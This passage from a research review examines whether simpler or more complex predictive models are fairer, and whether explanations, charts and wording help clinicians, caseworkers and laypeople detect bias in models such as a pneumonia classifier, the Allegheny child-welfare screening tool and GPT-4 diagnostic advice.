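In this example, though, going back to the full payment records raises repayments but cuts the poorer district's share from five loans to about three. The fourth rule helps that district because it also uses the address, and so puts some applicants ahead of others with identical records. The law may forbid this where the groups are races or sexes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that lawmakers should know what is lost under such a ban, and that many organisations already take disadvantages such as geography into account.

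The theorems also depend on these assumptions:

- Once all the inputs are known, group membership makes no difference to the outcome.
- The disadvantage holds at every level: the better the outcome that a set of inputs predicts, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have them. A lower average for the disadvantaged group isn't enough, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample.
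- The full rule is exactly right. A real complex model learns from limited data and may be wrong in ways that a simpler one isn't.
- The simple rule works by grouping people into cells. Whether anything similar holds for weighted sums, which include most points scores, is an open question.

The definition of equity matters too. Selecting more people from the disadvantaged group helps them if the selection is for a loan or a college place, but may harm them if it is for a child-neglect investigation.

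### Real data and the case for a model people can inspect

The theorems show only that a better rule exists, so a typical complex model may not be fairer than a typical simple one. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the number of inputs to a classifier and measured the gaps between groups in selection rates and in the share of true cases found. The results depended mainly on how strongly group membership, the other inputs and the outcome were correlated, and no general pattern emerged. The simpler model can even be fairer, as in Wang and colleagues' Florida data, where a points score had smaller racial gaps.

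The main counter-argument is that people can inspect a readable model for bias, a benefit Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge. Post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute for this inspection. Ferry and colleagues cite work in which researchers produced fair-looking explanations of an unfair model, and other work in which explanations had lower fidelity for some groups than for others.

An analyst can, however, find a gap in error rates between groups without a readable model. The calculation requires only predictions, outcomes and group labels, and is as easy for a foundation model as for a tally. A readable model is more useful for finding the cause. If a readmission score misses too many patients from one group, the analyst can see that it gives three points for each earlier admission, and ask whether those patients were less likely to be admitted when they needed to be.

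Repairing an unfair model is harder. Ferry and colleagues note that many fairness methods transform the inputs or adjust the outputs in ways that people can't follow, which defeats the purpose of a readable model. Algorithms can build short rule lists that meet a fairness target from the start, but they often need a lot of computing time. The obvious manual repair is to delete the suspicious input, but this is the kind of simplification that made the address informative to the lender. A hospital that deletes an input should therefore recalculate the error rates for each group, with their intervals, before it shows doctors the new score.

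## Can experts tell when a model is biased?

An analyst can measure a model's bias from its record on many past cases. A doctor using the model sees one prediction for one patient, before the outcome is known, and can notice bias only if something looks wrong with the prediction itself or with the explanation next to it.

### A pneumonia model that relied on age

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians spot such faults. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the university, and her colleagues tested this idea. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 US states.

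The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist.

Each clinician judged two patients without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

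Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have reduced accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss. Clinicians who saw a biased model with heat maps were still clearly less accurate than with no model.

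The heat maps did contain a clue to the bias. The researchers had trained the age-based model to predict age from X-rays and presented its output to the clinicians as a pneumonia prediction. Its map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of old age. The standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted the lung. Some clinicians who saw the highlighted bones still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

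According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both what this kind of explanation shows and what the particular one means. A doctor would have to know that the colours mark influence on the prediction, see that bones are the wrong place to look for pneumonia, and then work out that the model was probably responding to age, even though the map marks only locations. The prediction may not have looked odd either, since pneumonia in an 80-year-old is not surprising.

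On a ward, doctors could order another test or see whether antibiotics helped. They might also learn to distrust a model after months of use, whereas the participants saw only three biased predictions and had little chance to learn. But doctors on a ward would be busier, and a real model's bias would probably be subtler than a rule that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80. The experiment shows that an unfamiliar biased model can mislead trained clinicians, but it can't show how often this happens in hospitals or how it affects patients.

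### Bias that an explanation leaves out

A heat map over the bones at least shows the bias to someone who can interpret the map. Other explanations can show no sign of the bias, even if their predictions match the model's almost perfectly.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied whether experts can tell when a model is biased, using a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The 47 participants, whom the paper calls domain experts, were all law students; 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 some familiarity. When asked which of 37 inputs a model should leave out, the students most often chose race and gender. They most wanted it to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

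The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students wanted. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted inputs | 10% |
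| An explanation with none of these four inputs | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two wanted inputs | 88% |

All three explanations matched between 97% and 99% of the model's predictions, so differences in fidelity can't account for differences in trust. Most of the students' written reasons were also about whether race and gender appeared. Only about ten students saw each version, which is too few to tell 70% from 88%, but the gap between 10% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance.

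An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's decisions because other inputs are correlated with race. For example, a model might flag everyone in group A and nobody in group B, in a city where 95% of group A live in the north and 95% of group B live in the south. The rule "flag anyone who lives in the north" would agree with the model in 95% of cases. It would have high fidelity by the usual measure, but it wouldn't show a reader that the model used group membership.

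Removing the attribute from the model doesn't solve the problem either. If a designer deleted group membership and trained a new model to reproduce the old decisions, it could learn the rule about the north. It would then flag 95% of group A and 5% of group B, so the two groups would fare almost exactly as before, but an explanation that listed only the address would now be completely accurate.

The students' test can also fail in the other direction, because a model may use group membership in a way that helps the disadvantaged group, as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work on simple rules. A list of inputs doesn't show which group gains or loses from their use.

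Letting people ask questions about a model may help them notice bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of the remaining students a tool for exploring several explanations, and only one trusted the model. A judge could use such a tool to ask how the model treats defendants of different races. Six students are too few to show that this works, and a judge would still need to think of the question.

### Catching a wrong score

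Since August 2016, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The model turns county records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. Its first version predicted whether somebody would report the child again and whether the child would enter foster care.

For more than a year, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, often recording them as zero, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores in real cases, which no agency could ethically arrange as an experiment. They analysed 11,802 reports and compared the score shown with the one the tool should have given.

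Workers compensated well for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Later outcomes supported these choices. Of the families investigated, the agency later provided services to more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

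When scores were too high, the pattern was weaker and appeared only at the top of the scale. The tool labels the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still look up the correct records and had the details of the call, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is an open question whether people who start the job with a score already on the screen would do as well.

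The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, because a worker could have seen a zero where the records showed several earlier reports. But workers might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

The results don't prove that workers recognised the scores as wrong. Workers may have judged each family from the call and the records, and given the score little weight. That would protect families from a faulty score just as well, but also limit the benefit of a good one. Many of the errors were also small, and the corrected score is only a prediction.

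Pathologists who had less independent information were more easily misled. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimate. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some came from datasets unlike its training data.

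The model improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates (about 39 of 560, from 28 experts and 20 images), an expert who had been right without the model switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for a type of DNA test. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right, so the rate when the model was wrong must have been higher.

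Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the model. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same expert might answer 24% one day and 27% two weeks later. The study had no group that repeated the task without the model, so it can't separate this ordinary variation from automation bias.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring and found that the model's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, but it is a mistake for the expert to give a bad prediction the same weight as a good one. Under time pressure, experts relied more on the model. They didn't make the harmful switch more often, but when they made it, their answers were further from the truth.

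### The racial gap in child-welfare screening

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a software fault that had no particular connection to race. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether workers using the same tool widened or narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. The gap would have been 20 percentage points under the rule, but was 9 under the workers' decisions.

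The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Hypothetical rule | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

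The main finding held, but another reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% compared with 46.5%). In the second, the workers were more accurate (50.4% compared with 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Any such comparison is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened to a family if the county had made the opposite decision.

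On the new figures, the hypothetical rule would also have selected more of these children for investigation than workers did, about 59% compared with about 47%. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 15 partly because the two rates were similar in the original data. When they tried other cut-offs on those data, the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20, although 15 gave nearly the largest difference between Black and White children.

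To find out how the workers had narrowed the gap, the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. The workers knew many things that the score left out:

- They knew the allegation itself. One caseworker wanted to investigate a family with a very low score because a mother was reportedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine.
- They knew what had happened recently. A family might get a high score again after an anonymous caller repeated a complaint that the agency had just investigated and found to be baseless.
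- They knew when an investigation would be pointless. One report had the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody.
- They knew how the records came about. Families who use public services leave a trail in the county's data, while those who can pay for private therapy don't.

A blog post by GroupLens (2022) with the same title as the study describes a worker who disregarded a ten-year-old prison record because it had no bearing on the current report. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public services and the courts, so a worker who discounts old or irrelevant records will, on average, lower the assessed risk of Black families more than that of other families.

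This could narrow the gap even if no worker noticed it. Several workers said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers suspected that the scores reflected racial bias in who gets reported, and tried to allow for it. Cheng and colleagues can't say how much each of these habits contributed.

The strongest criticism comes from *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), by Rittenhouse and two people who helped to develop the tool, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. They call the comparison with the hypothetical rule "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone, and they instead compare workers with the tool to workers without it. Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that introducing the tool cut the racial gap in investigations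 by 3.3 points, from about 11, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

They also estimate that the workers who corrected the tool's bias were themselves biased before it was introduced, when they were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child with the same potential for future maltreatment.

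Both sets of findings can be true, because a tool that would produce a large gap by itself can still reduce the gap when people use it, depending on which decisions it changes. The reduction was largest among high-risk reports, which the tool sends for investigation by default. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of these reports rose for both races after the tool came into use, and slightly more for White children. Workers may previously have left more high-risk White families uninvestigated.

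The estimate of 3.3 points assumes that nothing else changed the gap when the tool was introduced. Cheng and colleagues point out that policies and practices were also changing around that time. Their corrected figures, which cover fewer years and count children instead of reports, show a fall of only 0.7 points.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills with a different child-protection agency, avoids this problem because it randomised which families' scores workers could see. Access to the tool reduced harm to children and racial disparities. Workers' discussions also shifted towards matters the tool didn't cover, which suggests that the score let them focus on what only they could know. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4% of the children in that agency's system were Black, so the result may not apply to a county like Allegheny, where half of the reports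 involve a Black child.

### One case at a time

A worker who notices that a child is already in custody has reason to doubt that child's score. To discover that scores are too high for Black families in general, the worker would need to compare many families and know what happened to them, and skill with individual cases doesn't provide that information.

A doctor would find it hard to confirm from their own cases that a model misses a larger share of readmissions in one group of patients than in another, even if the gap were as large as 30% versus 20%. If one patient in ten is readmitted, a doctor who discharged ten patients from each group every week would need almost three years of perfect records, which most doctors don't keep, to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

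Many experts never learn the outcomes. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screening staff did not find out what happened to the families they had referred for investigation or turned away. A loan officer can see which borrowers default, but not whether the applicants the bank rejected would have repaid.

People react to biased mistakes when somebody points them out. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed online participants, who were not lending experts, a series of loan applicants with risk assessments and outcomes. Some participants saw assessments that were obviously biased against women. Participants' opinion of the assessor fell as soon as they saw one mistake, and fell further when the mistakes came from bias.

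But their ratings also depended on who had supposedly made the assessment. Participants rated an algorithm as less fair than a human analyst who gave the same answers, and they rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased algorithm. A bank that relied on its staff's sense of fairness could therefore reject an unbiased algorithm in favour of a biased analyst.

Someone who examines the whole model can find faults that are almost invisible in a single case. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital records. Examining how it worked showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. A doctor who saw this in one patient's explanation might find it reasonable, because families often call a priest when someone is dying. But the model could underestimate the risk for patients who would never ask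 for a priest, or for everybody if the hospital changed its visiting rules.

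## How do charts and wording change what people understand and trust?

The way an explanation is displayed affects whether anyone notices that a model relies on a person's sex or on a visit from a priest. The programs that calculate explanations usually also draw them, and they draw the same numbers in very different ways.

### Six displays of one prediction

The readmission patient's predicted risk is 60%, against 20% for an average patient. Prior admissions account for about 27 of the 40 extra percentage points, and living alone and age for a little over 6 each. Kaufman and colleagues catalogued 26 displays for explanations of this kind and tested six that differ widely:

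- A waterfall plot stacks one arrow per input, with the smallest at the bottom. Each arrow starts where the one below it ended. Here age would move the risk from 20% to 26%, living alone to 33% and prior admissions to 60%.
- A force plot lays the same contributions end to end in a single bar. Inputs that raise the prediction sit to the left of the 60% mark in red, and inputs that lower it sit to the right in blue, with the largest nearest the mark. This patient would have three red sections and no blue ones.
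- A two-sided bar chart, the usual display for LIME, gives each input a bar that points one way if it raises the prediction and the other way if it lowers it. Beside it are the predicted probabilities and a table of the patient's values.
- A coloured table, from a program called ELI5, prints each contribution in its own row, from deep green for the largest increases to deep red for the largest decreases.
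- A what-if curve, or ceteris-paribus profile, shows how the prediction changes as one input varies. Each input has its own plot, and the reader judges its importance by how far the curve rises and falls.
- A rule, from a method called Anchors, gives conditions under which the model nearly always reaches the same answer. For this patient it could be "at least two prior admissions, lives alone, aged 67 or over: high risk".

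The arrows, bars and table all show how much each input contributed and in which direction. Readers have to estimate this from the what-if curves. They can't get it from the rule, which lists age and admissions side by side even though admissions contribute four times as much.

Colours can mislead too. Some participants disliked SHAP's use of red for increases, because in their task an increase made loan approval more likely. Red would suit an increase in the risk of readmission, but ELI5's table would show that increase in green.

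### Clearer charts, lower trust

Kaufman and colleagues showed these displays to 438 people recruited online and ran follow-up comparisons with another 380. Nearly three quarters of the 818 were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. The model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

Each participant saw one type of display across seven scenarios. One scenario paired a man and a woman who were identical except for their sex, and only one of them got the loan. All the displays used the same contributions, so the study compared ways of drawing an explanation, not ways of calculating it. The comprehension score counted correct answers about what the model had decided, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed the decision each way. Perceived bias and trust were scored by totalling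 answers to further questions.

| | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided bars (LIME) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| Waterfall plot (SHAP) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Force plot (SHAP) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Coloured table (ELI5) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| What-if curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Rules (Anchors) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Comprehension averaged about 39 with the displays that state each contribution and 23 with the two that don't. Some of this gap came from the test, because most of the questions were about the size or direction of contributions, which people could read off a bar. What-if curves give different information, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not have captured what people learned from the curves.

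People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias explained this link, and comprehension had no measurable effect of its own once the analysis controlled for it. Ten more correct answers went with 2.7 more points of perceived bias, and each of those points went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, for a total drop of about six points. Lower trust was sensible because the model approved hardly any women.

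A correlation like this could also arise if careful readers are more critical of everything. Kaufman and colleagues therefore made three further comparisons, each between two groups of about 75 people who saw nearly the same thing. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the contributions on the what-if curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
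| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Add what-if curves to a bar display instead of simplifying it | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Printing the contributions helped people understand the model, and they then saw more bias in it and trusted it less. The fairer model approved similar shares of men and women, and of younger and older applicants, but was slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%). People trusted it more, so a clear display didn't make them suspicious of every model. Some still called it discriminatory because sex and age appeared on the screen at all.

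The last comparison is the most worrying for a hospital or bank. The model was equally biased in both versions, and people understood it almost equally well, but those shown the extra curves thought it was less biased and trusted it more. A developer could therefore pass a comprehension test with a display that makes bias harder to notice.

The choice of chart affected participants' trust much less than whether they liked or agreed with the outcome. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it shouldn't. Doctors may similarly trust a model more when it shares their opinion of a patient, even without a personal benefit such as a loan at stake.

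### When more detail reassures

More information can also have the opposite effect on trust. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model whose only rule was that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right about 93.7% of candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right about 94.8%.

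The researchers recruited 83 laypeople online and asked each to judge whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. Another group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others.

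All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The similar candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted that every Black man would fail, including the many who had passed.

Participants who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups combined. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also reported more trust than the group with the least information (25.3 compared with 16.8).

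The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. Of four questions about fairness and ethics, only the one about race showed a statistically significant difference between groups. On that question, people with the least information rated the model 3.9 out of 7 for fairness, and both other groups rated it 4.8. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

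Kaufman and colleagues' participants became less trusting when they got more information, while Correll and colleagues' became more trusting, probably because the added information differed in what it revealed about the model's fault. Readers who see a printed contribution for sex can tell that the model uses sex. A chart of a candidate's grades doesn't show what the model uses, but it can easily give the impression that the model considered grades.

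The amount of information also seems to matter. In Kaufman and colleagues' last comparison, people saw less bias when the display included extra curves, even though the curves were relevant and the contribution for sex was still on the screen. Other features of the display changed too, so it is unclear whether the curves distracted people or reassured them. Short explanations can also hide bias. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study mostly trusted a discriminatory model when its explanation left out race.

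A readmission model's error rate for dialysis patients would help a doctor decide whether to believe its prediction for a patient on dialysis. The model's overall accuracy, the number of patients in its training data and a chart of the patient's blood pressure would not help with that decision, though a screen could show all three correctly.

### Sentences, bars and warning labels

A designer could also state the bias outright. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, tested several ways of doing so with online participants in the United States, who chose which of two models should invest their money. One model earned the same return for men and women, say 50%. The other earned more on average but favoured one sex, for example by returning 40% to men and 80% to women.

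In the main experiment, with 1,326 people, participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw them as bars. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers encourage people to work out the difference between the sexes, whereas a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

But the next experiment by Gaba and colleagues didn't find the same advantage for text. It tested eight wordings and four styles of bar chart with 410 people, who chose the fair model slightly more often with bars (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues say the two results aren't comparable, because this experiment used only two sizes of bias while the main one covered a wide range. Even so, a designer can't rely on text alone to make people give more weight to fairness.

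People who chose the biased model may have understood it, because it paid more on average. Self-interest strongly influenced the choice. When people invested for themselves, 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair model if the biased one favoured their own sex, compared with 50% of men and 69% of women if it favoured the other sex. The differences were smaller when people invested for a client whose sex they didn't know, which is closer to the position of a loan officer or doctor.

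A plain warning had a larger effect than the choice between text and bars. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some with the label "This robot is unfair to a specific gender":

| | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| No label | 38.0% |
| Label on the biased model | 54.2% |
| Label on the fair model | 25.4% |

When the label was on the fair model, the bars still showed equal pay for men and women. Many participants evidently believed the label over the chart, although they didn't know what evidence the label was based on.

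Hospitals should be careful about when they show doctors a warning that a model is biased. An estimated gap between groups may be due to chance, and an unqualified warning could discourage doctors from using a model that treats both groups alike.

### Feeling that one understands

In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and how well they did on the questions was only 0.33. Changing a chart can affect how well people think they understand a model without affecting how well they actually do. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 laypeople online to learn how a program sorted restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Participants saw 20 examples and then predicted the program's answers for new sentences. Some saw heat maps that shaded each word by its importance, and others saw the same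 importance scores as bars.

People who saw heat maps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bars, but the type of explanation had no measurable effect on how many answers they predicted correctly. Neither display showed whether a word pushed the answer towards positive or negative, so neither could have helped much. When the researchers made the program partly random, participants' predictions got worse, but they didn't feel it had become less predictable. Participants who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well.

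These participants were laypeople using an unfamiliar program, but heat maps also did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour's pneumonia experiment. Still, clinicians in *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* judged a heat map of SHAP values the most useful of three displays for predicting which patients would need a breathing tube. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the specialists who run heart-lung machines preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual. These preferences don't show which display leads to better decisions.

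### Format and content among medical students

It is hard to tell whether people struggle with an explanation because of its format or because of what the numbers mean. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes with 94 laypeople and 69 medical students. They used QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other facts.

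Earlier research with British general practitioners had prompted the question. In 26% of cases, estimates from the QCancer tool changed how inclined the doctors were to refer a patient, but they reversed the decision in only 3%. In a follow-up, a chart showing how much each input contributed to the estimate didn't make doctors trust the tool more or follow it more often. The researchers wondered whether the doctors had found the chart hard to understand.

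Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with a simpler attribution called Occlusion-1. It sets one input to the value of a healthy baseline patient and records how far the prediction changes:

attribution of input i = f(patient) − f(patient with input i at its baseline value)

One fictional patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach at 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, the estimate would have been about 1.1%, so that symptom accounts for 30.8 percentage points of it.

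The calculation is easy to describe, but the six attributions on the screen add up to 108 points, more than three times the patient's risk. Her symptoms and other risk factors reinforce one another in the model, so changing any one of them can remove most of the risk. SHAP avoids this by dividing the difference from the baseline among the inputs, but its numbers are harder to explain.

Every participant saw SHAP as a chart. Half also saw the simpler attribution as a chart, and half saw it as text, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". They rated their own understanding out of 10:

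| | Laypeople | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP as a chart | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Simpler attribution as a chart | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Simpler attribution as text | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Laypeople felt they understood the simpler attribution better as text than as a chart, but the format made no measurable difference among the medical students. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, though their results support this more for laypeople than for students. The researchers also had no text version of SHAP, because they couldn't find a wording that was both accurate and readable. Laypeople trusted the text version of the simpler attribution more than the SHAP chart, while students trusted the simpler chart more than the SHAP chart.

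Participants then had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converted from odds, the results are:

| | Laypeople | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Simpler attribution | 24% | 39% |

Only the 39% was reliably better than guessing. Yet 86% of the students correctly named the most important input in at least three of their four cases, so they could read the ranking without knowing what the numbers measured. That may be enough for a doctor checking that the model is responding to a real symptom, but not for one who wants to know how much the risk would fall if the patient didn't have it. Nobody in the study decided whether to refer a patient, so it can't show which of these uses matters more in practice.

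Small details of the wording may have added to the difficulty. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, found that they prefer whole-number percentages and are confused by decimals and by figures that don't add up to 100%. The text for the patient with difficulty swallowing gave figures to three decimal places that added up to 108%.

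### Doctors who moved closer to the advice

With practising doctors, a written clinical explanation has a clear effect on acceptance. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions about short case descriptions. They saw a model's advice and then decided again. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. These are the average weights of advice:

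| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Faculty, the most senior doctors, moved about a third of the way to the model's figure when they saw only the result, and almost three quarters of the way when they also had the SHAP values and the interpretation. The changes among fellows and among doctors in surgical departments weren't statistically significant. The surgical doctors moved an average of 0.48 of the way with only the result, 0.50 with SHAP values added and 0.58 with the interpretation as well. Across all the doctors, usability ratings rose from 60 to 69 and then 73 out of 100, and trust and satisfaction also rose.

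The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the doctors ordered the right amount of blood, so it can't show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

The interpretation also added medical reasons that SHAP values don't contain, so the format wasn't the only difference. Doctors may have followed the advice more closely because they could check those reasons against the patient's record, or because the text sounded like a colleague, and a higher weight of advice is consistent with both explanations.

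### Radiologists and a language model's reasons

A language model can write such explanations for every case. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats and measured whether doctors reached the right diagnosis. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience, to one of four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken:

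- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. For the list, GPT-4's diagnosis is the one at the top.

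| | Change in radiologists' accuracy | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points | 75% | 31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points | 65% (80% anywhere on the list) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning was clearly more accurate than the radiologists who worked alone. It also beat the group with a bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the group with the list by 9.7. Length can't explain its lead over the list group, because the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189.

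Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was right. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis resisted GPT-4's mistakes about as well as those who saw its reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it contained an error. If they had been checking the steps closely, the errors should have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis.

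GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so part of the 12.2 points may come from GPT-4's better diagnoses. The reasoning group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But it had no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. An explanation may have made the least difference in those cases.

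The step-by-step diagnoses were wrong for only four of the 20 patients, so the 30% depends heavily on those four cases. The radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis before they saw the advice. Some may have made GPT-4's mistake on their own, especially with difficult scans.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. For three of the 20 patients, the correct diagnosis was on GPT-4's list but not at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. They expect lists to work better with more accurate models, whose top entry would be wrong less often.

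Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that a language model's explanation, such as its step-by-step reasoning, may not reflect how it reached its answer. A radiologist can check the written reasons against the scan and reject a diagnosis that the scan doesn't support. But the reasons may fit the scan and still leave out what led the model to its diagnosis, such as the patient's age.

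## How do experts differ from novices and from one another?

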